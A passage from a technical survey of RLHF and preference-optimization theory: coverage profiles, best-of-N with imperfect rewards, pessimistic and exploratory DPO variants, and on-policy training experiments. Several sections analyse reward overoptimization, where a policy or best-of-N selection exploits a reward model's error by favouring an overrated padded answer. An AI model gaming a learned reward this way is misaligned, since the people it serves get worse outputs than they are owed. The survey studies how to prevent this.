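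This argument requires bounded rewards. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbounded rewards, any method of selecting among a model's samples can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, even as the reward model's pairwise error and a tail measure of coverage both go to zero.

### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues study a measure that looks only at the tail. For a target distribution π and a model π̂, the coverage profile is

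Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P( π(a | x) / π̂(a | x) ≥ N ), with a drawn from π.

Cov_N is the share of the target's responses that the model gives at most 1/N as often as the target does, so a lower value means better coverage. The third row of the table shows Cov_100(π ‖ π_ref).

The profile determines, at least in the worst case, how well best-of-N sampling can work. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward is accurate and lies between 0 and 1, and Cov_M is at most 1/2, then 2M log(1/ε) samples are enough to come within Cov_M + ε of the target's expected reward. In the 200-token example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 920 samples come within 0.016 of π's expected reward. For any model and target, there is also a reward function on which best-of-N falls short of the target's expected reward by at least half of Cov_2N.

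Developers usually track cross-entropy instead, the average negative log-probability of the data under the model. It equals KL(π_D ‖ π̂) plus a constant, where π_D is the distribution that generated the data. KL is the mean of the log density ratio, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under π_D and appears in none of 1,000 training examples, which happens 37% of the time. A model that matches the observed frequencies gives that response probability zero, so its KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.001 for every N.

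A model with lower cross-entropy can also have worse coverage. Suppose one of two answers is right for 90% of prompts, the other is right for the remaining 10%, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups of prompts.

| Model's split between the answers | KL | Cov_5 | Success with 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.69 | 0 | 97% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.33 | 10% | 94% |

Chen and colleagues produced this effect by training a small transformer to find paths through layered graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, and the data used one of them. One rule selected the path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule selected it in the rest. The two kinds of graph were too hard for the model to tell apart. KL fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved and then worsened as the model specialized in the common rule. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than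 KL did.

### How next-token training improves coverage

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues explains why ordinary training often gives good coverage anyway. Suppose the class of models is finite and contains π_D, and let π̂ be the model that makes n training responses most probable. Then, for N ≥ 8 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) ≤ constant × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Response length does not appear in the bound, but KL can be at least H/(4n) for responses of H tokens, even in a class with a single parameter.

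If a model gives a training response less than 1/N of its true probability, that response lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log N relative to π_D. Because π̂ has the highest likelihood in the class, its total log-likelihood is at least that of π_D. It must therefore offset these losses with chance gains on other responses, and those gains are limited, so π̂ can underestimate only a few responses this badly. The proof bounds the number of such responses, regardless of how badly π̂ underestimates each one, which is why the bound does not depend on response length.

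A second graph experiment supported this. The paths had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps, and a small share of the graphs was too hard to learn. At the end of training, KL was proportional to path length, while the coverage profile was the same for all three lengths.

The theorem assumes an exact maximizer. Chen and colleagues show that coverage can still worsen with length after one pass of stochastic gradient descent, and that normalizing the gradients removes this dependence in a linear model. The theorem also concerns coverage of the training data, which helps only if the data contain good responses. If 10% of the data's responses to a task are correct, a coverage profile of ε at N relative to the data can become 10ε at 10N relative to the correct responses. Both experiments used small synthetic tasks, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure a large language model's coverage.

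### Selecting among N samples with an imperfect reward

Because the reward model in preference training has errors, more samples can make the result worse. In the three-response example, suppose again that the reward model scores the padded answer 1.0 instead of 0.1 and is otherwise correct.

| N | Best-of-N returns the padded answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.70 |
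| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.10 |

A small N often misses the thorough answer, and a large N almost always turns up the padded one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off for a single prompt. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error under π_ref, and C the comparator's average coefficient. For rewards between 0 and 1 and N at least of order C log(1/ε), the loss of best-of-N is at most of order

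C log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε.

The C log(1/ε)/N term reflects the risk that none of the N samples is as good as the comparator's responses. The √N · ε term comes from the change-of-measure inequality. Best-of-N returns any given response with at most N times its probability under π_ref, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. N therefore controls both the amount of search and the strength of regularization.

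With the best N, the bound is of order (C ε² log(1/ε))^(1/3). When C ≥ 16, no method can guarantee a loss below ¼ √C · ε, even with unlimited samples. For C = 25 and ε = 0.001, the best-of-N expression is 0.056 and √C · ε is 0.005, ignoring constants. Part of this gap is unavoidable for best-of-N, because on some problems it loses at least about ε^(2/3) whatever N is. The gap closes, up to a logarithmic factor, if the comparator's worst-case ratio is also small.

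InferenceTimePessimism, their alternative, samples from the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, without training a model:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and use their scores to estimate a threshold λ.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β).
3. Draw responses from π_ref and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

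In the example with β = 0.05, the threshold is 0.57, so the method never accepts the plain answer, whose reward is 0.5. It returns the thorough answer 91% of the time and the padded one 9%, so its average true reward is 0.74. It accepts about one draw in nine, and a larger budget doesn't change the result.

The guarantee has the same three terms as χPO's, with ε in place of the statistical error. The best β, which again depends on the unknown C, gives a loss of order √C · ε. Sampling takes about 1/β samples, up to logarithmic factors, while sampling from the KL-regularized policy in the same way can take about exp(1/β) samples.

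Huang and colleagues tested both methods with N = 8,192 on maths and science questions. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. OASST was the smallest of their four reward models and ARMO-RM the largest.

| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
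| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +4.2 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM | +63.7 ± 1.8 | +53.2 ± 1.8 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N did worse than a single sample, and pessimism prevented this drop. With the strong one, pessimism brought no improvement and somewhat reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy. The comparison also favours the new method, since the table uses its best β but a fixed N for best-of-N. Many differences on the other tasks were within statistical error. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because responses were scored only as right or wrong. With such scoring, the average and worst-case coefficients are equal for a policy that keeps only π_ref's correct responses, so in theory a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal.

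### What developers can measure

| Quantity | What it takes to estimate |
|---|---|
| KL or the coverage profile of a trained policy relative to π_ref | samples from the trained policy and both models' log-probabilities |
| C of a trained policy | the same, but very rare responses can dominate the average |
| C of π_ref's correct responses | samples from π_ref and a reliable checker |
| C of the best policy | the true reward, which nobody observes |
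| Any of these for data from another model | also that model's log-probabilities |

Averaging density ratios is unreliable for long sequences. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ratio's variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32. The true variance must be higher for 64 steps, but most of it comes from sequences too rare to appear in the sample. A share of responses, such as the coverage profile, is easier to estimate because no single response can dominate it.

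Single-policy guarantees depend on the comparator, and Steier notes that nobody can compute the best policy's coefficient exactly from data. He suggests approximate diagnostics such as the effective sample size, which is roughly n/C. With C = 7.3, 10,000 responses from π_ref are equivalent to about 1,400 from the new policy. The coverage profile relative to the training data can't be computed exactly either, because π_D is unknown. Distillation is an exception, because the teacher's log-probabilities are available.

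Chen and colleagues also propose a tournament for choosing among checkpoints. It compares each checkpoint with every rival and measures the share of held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. A checkpoint's score is its largest such share, and the tournament picks the checkpoint with the lowest score. This requires only model probabilities. In the graph task, the tournament's choice was better for best-of-N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

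When a checker can verify a model's outputs, coverage is the model's success rate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) drew 10,000 samples from each of several Qwen models to measure how often they produced a target quotation. Models that lacked coverage of the quotation failed to learn it from reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) measured how often at least one of k attempts at a task succeeded. Post-training raised this rate for the smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but the largest base models overtook their post-trained versions when given enough attempts. An extensively post-trained model may therefore cover some tasks less well than its base model.

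### Preference data from another model

Public preference datasets make coverage harder to assess because developers reuse them across models. For example, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained both a Llama and a Qwen model on each of five such datasets. Studies of reused data tend to report benchmark scores or likelihoods instead of coverage coefficients.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from another model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. When trained on its own responses, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the data rather than its quality. Poor coverage would produce this pattern, but changing the source also changed the responses themselves, and benchmark scores cannot separate the two effects.

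*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) uses likelihood as a practical proxy for coverage. It trains student models on a teacher's reasoning traces, and a student may learn little through DPO from traces it would almost never write. The paper finds that the traces most likely under the teacher are also highly likely under the students, so the teacher's probabilities can help select the data. It also proposes fine-tuning the student on easy questions before DPO to make the preferred responses more likely. A high likelihood shows that the student could have written a trace, but not that the dataset covers the responses the student will give after training.

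A learner may be able to avoid overoptimization without measuring coverage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) analyses PEPO, an algorithm that does not need the probabilities of the policy that generated the data. PEPO's guarantee still depends only on how well the data cover the comparator. The theorem applies to finite sets of prompts and responses with no shared structure, so it does not yet explain generalization in a language model.

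## 2024 to 2026: when the model's own outputs must be sampled and labelled

Pessimism and better loss functions help a learner use its comparisons well, but they cannot supply information that the comparisons lack. Suppose a prompt has many ordinary responses with reward 0.5 and one unusual response, which π_ref produces with probability 0.001. The unusual response has a reward of either 1 or 0. Three hundred comparisons contain 600 sampled responses, and the chance that none is the unusual one is 0.999^600, or about 55%. In that case, both reward functions fit the labels equally well, and any algorithm returns the same policy whichever one is true.

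If that policy gives the unusual response with probability p, it loses (1 − p)/2 when the response is good and p/2 when it is bad. The two losses add up to 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25, whatever the loss function or model size. A validation set from the same source doesn't help much, since another 300 pairs have the same 55% chance of missing the response. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 1,500 pairs, and even then the response may appear in only one or two noisy comparisons.

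*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences, but that this ambiguity is harmless if both lead to the same outcome. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), if people see everything and compare all possibilities, their choice probabilities determine the optimal policy. In the example, however, the comparisons leave out a response whose reward changes what the model should do.

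A wrong guess about the unusual response adds only 0.001 to the reward model's mean squared error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but no fixed level of error is low enough for every data distribution.

### Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates

New labels on the trained model's responses can correct some of these mistakes quickly, because a policy that exploits an error in the reward produces the responses that annotators need to see. In the three-response example, π_ref gives the padded answer 1% of the time. A KL-regularized policy trained on a reward model that overrates this answer gives it 24% of the time at β = 0.1. Ten comparisons between responses from π_ref have an 82% chance of missing the padded answer, compared with 0.4% for ten comparisons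 between responses from the trained policy. Unlabelled samples, such as those in HyPO, can only hold the policy near π_ref.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with unfinished responses. Some mistakes arise only when a model continues text it wrote itself, so training on curated pairs may improve the ranking of the curated responses but leave those mistakes largely uncorrected.

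Underestimates are harder to correct. If the learner undervalues a good response or has never seen it, the policy rarely produces it, so annotators rarely label it.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove that online DPO can fail for this reason. In each round, online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a label, adds the pair to the dataset and retrains. Their example has two responses, with rewards 1 and 0.5. The reference policy π_ref gives the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 1/518 for β = 0.02. The policy class contains only π_ref and the optimal penalized policy, which almost always gives the better response.

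In most rounds, both samples are the worse response. Comparing a response with itself gives a DPO loss of log 2 for every policy, so π_ref remains one of the minimizers. The better response has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 259 rounds. Until it appears, the policy can stay at π_ref, whose penalized score is about 0.37 below the optimum. With β = 0.01, the corresponding number of rounds is about 134,000. Offline DPO and PPO also fail when π_ref gives the better response such a low probability.

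Choosing a different π_ref does not remove the problem. For any reference policy over K responses, with K at most exp(1/(8β)), some reward function makes the least likely response the only good one, and online DPO can then fail for K/2 rounds. In the two-response example, however, the learner can avoid the problem by trying the other policy in the class.

### XPO's exploration bonus

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, makes the learner try such policies. Each round has three steps:

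1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from π_ref.
2. Obtain a label and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Find the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on all comparisons so far plus α Σ log π(b | x), where the sum runs over the responses b that came from π_ref.

The term XPO adds lowers the probability of responses from π_ref. It is the supervised term from the 2024 offline methods with its sign reversed. Those methods penalize a policy for having a large advantage over π_ref under its own implicit reward, whereas XPO encourages this. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO selects the one that would be best if its implicit reward were correct. If that reward is wrong, the policy produces responses that the reward scores too high, and new labels on them correct the error.

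In the two-response example, the DPO loss is the same for π_ref and the optimal policy when the two sampled responses are identical. XPO's bonus breaks the tie in favor of the optimal policy, because the worse response has a log-probability of −18.75 under that policy and nearly 0 under π_ref. XPO therefore switches to the optimal policy after one round.

Sampling the other response from π_ref also matters, because if both came from a policy that nearly always gives the same response, most pairs would compare that response with itself. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration even when π_ref has good coverage.

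The guarantee depends on coverability, C_cov, instead of coverage by π_ref. C_cov is the largest density ratio that any policy in the class can have relative to a data-collection distribution chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. If every policy over the three responses is allowed, the largest ratio is 100 relative to π_ref but 3 relative to a uniform distribution, so C_cov is 3. In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2, however small β is.

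XPO comes within ε of the best penalized score after about C_cov log|Π| / ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the range of rewards. Because the bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β, reducing β as comparisons accumulate can also give a guarantee for true reward.

The bound is useful only for a much more restricted class than the set of all policies, for which C_cov equals the number of possible responses. The bonus makes the objective non-convex, even for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to become harder as β shrinks. They report no experiments. The theorem covers the best policy from all rounds, so a practitioner must use validation data to identify it.

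Retraining a language model after every label would be impractical. A version with larger batches needs a similar total number of comparisons but still takes on the order of C_cov / ε rounds.

The error bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest reward. Xie and colleagues considered this exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues took the same view for offline learning. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disproved this for online learning by introducing SE-POPO, an algorithm whose sample complexity does not grow exponentially with the reward range. An online learner can often avoid wide reward gaps by comparing responses of similar quality.

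### Few labels can still require many samples

XPO reduces the number of labels needed, but it does not make a rare response easy to find. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts labels and samples separately. The learner observes a response's features only after the model has generated it, and can then request a label. The paper assumes policies that are softmax-linear relative to π_ref, with d features.

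For rewards with a range of 1, they prove that an algorithm must either label at least an eighth as many responses as exist or draw on the order of

min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) )

samples from the model, where C is the optimal policy's worst-case density ratio. This holds even if the learner may sample from any policy in the class. When β = 0.05 and d is large, the bound grows with C until it reaches about 22,000 samples.

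In the proof, the learner must find one good response that π_ref rarely gives. It can sample from π_ref until the response appears, which takes about C samples, or search for another policy that gives the response more often. Only policies whose parameters point in nearly the right direction give it more often, and the number of attempts needed to find that direction by trial and error grows exponentially with d.

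SpannerSampling draws more samples so that it needs fewer labels. It first draws many pairs from π_ref and requests labels only when a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier labels have not measured well. The number of labels in this phase stays bounded however many pairs the model generates. The algorithm then repeatedly fits a reward, samples responses from the corresponding policy and requests labels for them, while ignoring the fitted reward in poorly measured directions. It obtains each of these responses by drawing about C responses from π_ref and accepting one.

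Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for d = 10, β = ε = 0.1 and a reward range of 1 are about 10,000 labels and C times 10 billion samples. The sample bound is polynomial, as the theory requires, but far too large to be practical. Foster and colleagues also prove that no label-efficient algorithm can run in polynomial time if it explores only with policies from the class, as XPO does.

For token-by-token generation, another algorithm replaces C with a coefficient for single tokens, provided that the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form. This coefficient can be far smaller than C, as the earlier example with a ratio of 1.1 per token shows.

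### How one round improves the next

XPO and SpannerSampling add deliberate exploration. Kim and colleagues instead analyse ordinary on-policy DPO with large batches. In each round, the algorithm samples pairs of responses from the current policy, labels them and minimizes the DPO loss on the new batch, still using the original π_ref in the loss.

An invented example with ten responses shows what new batches add. The reference policy π_ref gives a stock answer 99.2% of the time and each of nine better answers 0.09% of the time. Each better answer has a reward 1 higher than the stock answer, and β is 1/7, so the optimal penalized policy gives all ten about equally often. To find this policy, the learner must estimate how each better answer compares with the other responses. Only 0.18% of pairs sampled from π_ref compare a given better answer with a different response, versus 18% of pairs sampled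 from the optimal policy. Even a rough approximation of the optimal policy would be a much better source of comparisons than π_ref.

The offline lower bound of Kim and colleagues uses a reference policy of this kind. On the hardest problems, a method that learns only from π_ref's pairs cannot reduce the error in the policy's parameters faster than √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons. It therefore needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to bring that error below ε. C is the largest feature-based coefficient within distance R of the target. R here limits how far the target's parameters lie from those of π_ref, and is not the reward range. In the example, R is 7 and C is about e⁷, or 1,100.

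This result is compatible with the 1/ε rates for the penalized score because it measures error in the parameters rather than in the score. A parameter error of ε gives a KL divergence from the target of at most ε², and the loss in penalized score is β times that divergence.

On-policy training does better because the coefficient falls as the policy approaches the target. Let C(r) be the largest coefficient over policies within distance r. If the current policy is at distance r, the next one is at a distance of at most about

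√( R² C(r) / n ),

after a batch of n comparisons. This leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of features, and assumes that β is about 1/R. Kim and colleagues call the effect coverage improvement. The table applies the formula with R = 7, n = 5,000 and C(r) = e^r.

| Round | Distance before | C(r) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,100 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 27 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
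| 4 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The formula guarantees progress in the first round only if n exceeds C, so the learner still pays for π_ref's poor coverage once. In later rounds, C(r) approaches 1 and the distance levels off near R/√n, so reaching ε also requires n to be at least R²/ε². The number of rounds is of order log(R/ε). Kim and colleagues give the total as

max( R²/ε², C log(R/ε) ),

up to further logarithmic factors. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5,000 comparisons, while the offline bound is 100,000. The omitted factors matter at this scale, since the four batches in the table already contain 20,000 comparisons. For a single batch from π_ref, however, the formula behind the table would require more than 5 million.

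Coverage thus adds to the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy instead of multiplying it. The same was true when Zhao and colleagues allowed a second round of labels. Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential because the factor multiplying C falls from 1/ε² to log(R/ε). The total saving is smaller and, with the figures above, levels off at a factor of C/R², or about 20, as ε shrinks, because both methods eventually need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε².

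Batches can vary in size. If C(r) grows fast enough with r, the learner can start with a batch of order C, use smaller ones as coverage improves, and finish with one of order R²/ε². The number of rounds then depends only on log R. This suggests collecting more labels at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the policy must be precise.

The theorem assumes softmax-linear policies, a policy class that contains the target, target responses whose features vary in every direction, and a mild condition on how C(r) grows. The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same rewards that define the target. The constants are large. With βR = 1, the squared-error bound for each round contains a factor of 52e⁴, about 2,800, in addition to the feature and logarithmic factors. The figures here therefore show how the two requirements scale but do not predict dataset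 size.

### Distilling rewards on the model's own responses

When a reward model supplies the feedback, the learner can use the score differences directly instead of turning them into random wins and losses. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of this kind of on-policy training shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a limit set by the reward model's error. The theorem uses a different coverage coefficient, based on average absolute deviations, and the number of rounds needed again grows only logarithmically.

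REBEL, an earlier distillation method, penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original π_ref. If every round is solved exactly, K rounds at penalty strength β give a policy proportional to π_ref exp(K r̂ / β). Five rounds at β = 0.1 are then equivalent to one at β = 0.02, and further rounds push the policy towards giving only the highest-scoring response. Kim and colleagues correct this either by keeping the original π_ref in the loss or by subtracting the reward already incorporated into the policy.

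### Experiments with fresh and fixed responses

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and used a separate reward model to judge its responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. In fixed-data training, DPO and preference distillation each made three passes over the data, and REBEL made five.

| Method | Fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
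|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with reward correction | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

On-policy DPO finished about 4 points above DPO on fixed data. REBEL declined by 0.9 points after the third round and the corrected version did not decline. This matches the theory, but a 0.9-point decline could also be chance. Six tests of knowledge and reasoning showed little difference between fixed and fresh data.

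They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO that reused the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. Both methods started with the same data and made the same number of passes, but on-policy DPO used more labels because it received a new set in every round. The results therefore support using fresh samples but do not show how many labels they save.

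The policy does not have to generate new responses after every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using an answer checker for maths problems and a reward model for chat.

| Updates between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
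|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| No refresh (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | – |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

On maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On both tasks, any regular refreshing clearly outperformed offline training. These results are consistent with the idea that a few improvements in coverage provide most of the benefit, though the experiment did not measure coverage.

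### Choosing half the comparisons before training

On-policy DPO needs a first batch large enough to overcome π_ref's poor coverage. Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that avoids this requirement by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. That distribution is chosen before training using only the features of the prompts and responses, so choosing it requires no labels.

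The fixed distribution comes from G-optimal design, a classical method that chooses experiments to minimize the largest variance of any prediction. Comparisons measure only differences, so Kim and colleagues adapt the method by first finding a design over the responses to each prompt and measuring features relative to their average under that design. They then decide how often to use each prompt.

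In the three-response example, the single feature is 0 for the plain answer, 3 for the thorough one and −4 for the padded one. The best design samples the thorough and padded answers half the time each, because their features are farthest apart. In the ten-response example, the best design samples every answer equally often. About 9% of the pairs in the first batch then come from the design and compare a given better answer with a different one. Only 0.18% of the pairs sampled from π_ref make that comparison.

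Two rounds are enough. The first uses the designed comparisons to find a policy with good coverage, and the second uses that policy's responses to make the estimate accurate where it matters for the target policy. Each round takes about dR²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the error, weighted by how much the features vary under the target policy, below ε. With d = 10, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, this is 49,000 comparisons, and doubling R to 14 raises it to 196,000. The formula for on-policy DPO would give about 6 million, because e^14 is about 1.2 million. An exploration algorithm in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* uses batches of comparable size but takes about d rounds and must recompute its sampling policy after each one.

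With the designed sampler, the number of labels no longer depends on C, but the learner must still find the responses to label. Kim and colleagues assume that the features of all possible responses are available, and their method solves a design problem for every prompt. A language model has far too many possible responses for this to be practical. If the learner can discover features only by sampling, the lower bound of Foster and colleagues applies, and finding a rare response may still take about C samples. Kim and colleagues did not include the designed sampler in their experiments.

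### When other models' responses work better

In practice, other models can supply responses that π_ref rarely gives. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared UltraFeedback's responses, which come from many models, with responses from the model being trained. PairRM, a preference model, labelled both sets. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round of DPO.

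| Starting model | Before | UltraFeedback responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained about three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own responses, but four times as much once it had trained on UltraFeedback. It scored 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses, compared with 33.3% when it started with UltraFeedback. Phi-2 hardly changed with either kind of data, so its results provide little evidence.

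Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and once it is stronger it needs good responses. To test whether variety and quality mattered even when Zephyr hadn't written the responses, they trained it on Llama-3's, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Llama-3's responses raised the fine-tuned model's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more training on UltraFeedback.

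The paper also proposes a test for choosing between two sets of responses. A preference model compares responses from the model being trained with the static responses to the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. Llama-3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons, and those of the fine-tuned Zephyr won 40%. (The paper's printed formula for this score is reversed, but its algorithm and results use the score as described here.) Across five models and 15 starting points, the test picked the better set for DPO 14 times, although for the weakest models the results from the two sets often differed by only a point or two. The test did less well with another training loss, SLiC-HF. It favoured Llama-3's own responses after a round of training on UltraFeedback, but training on them with SLiC-HF cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

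These results fit a theory based on coverage better than a rule that on-policy data are always best. If a model almost never writes a good response, labels on its own samples mostly rank poor responses against each other. Responses from other models can then serve as the designed comparisons. But Sun and colleagues did not measure coverage coefficients, so their experiments do not show that coverage caused the pattern.

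### The annotator also needs coverage

On-policy training can move the model towards responses that its annotator judges inaccurately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the labels do not follow the true preferences, the policy will learn the annotator's preferences instead. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled comparisons used to train one with 3 billion. Training on a fixed dataset worked consistently better than training on the larger model's own responses. The paper attributes this to the fixed data being closer to what the smaller model had seen in training.

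Most of the on-policy experiments above also took their labels from reward models or preference models. Such labels are new to the policy, but they contain no new information about what people prefer. If the comparisons used to train a reward model never included the unusual response from the start of this section, its score for that response is a guess, and sampling the response again only repeats the guess. To find out whether the true reward is 1 or 0, a person must judge the response or the answer itself must be checked.
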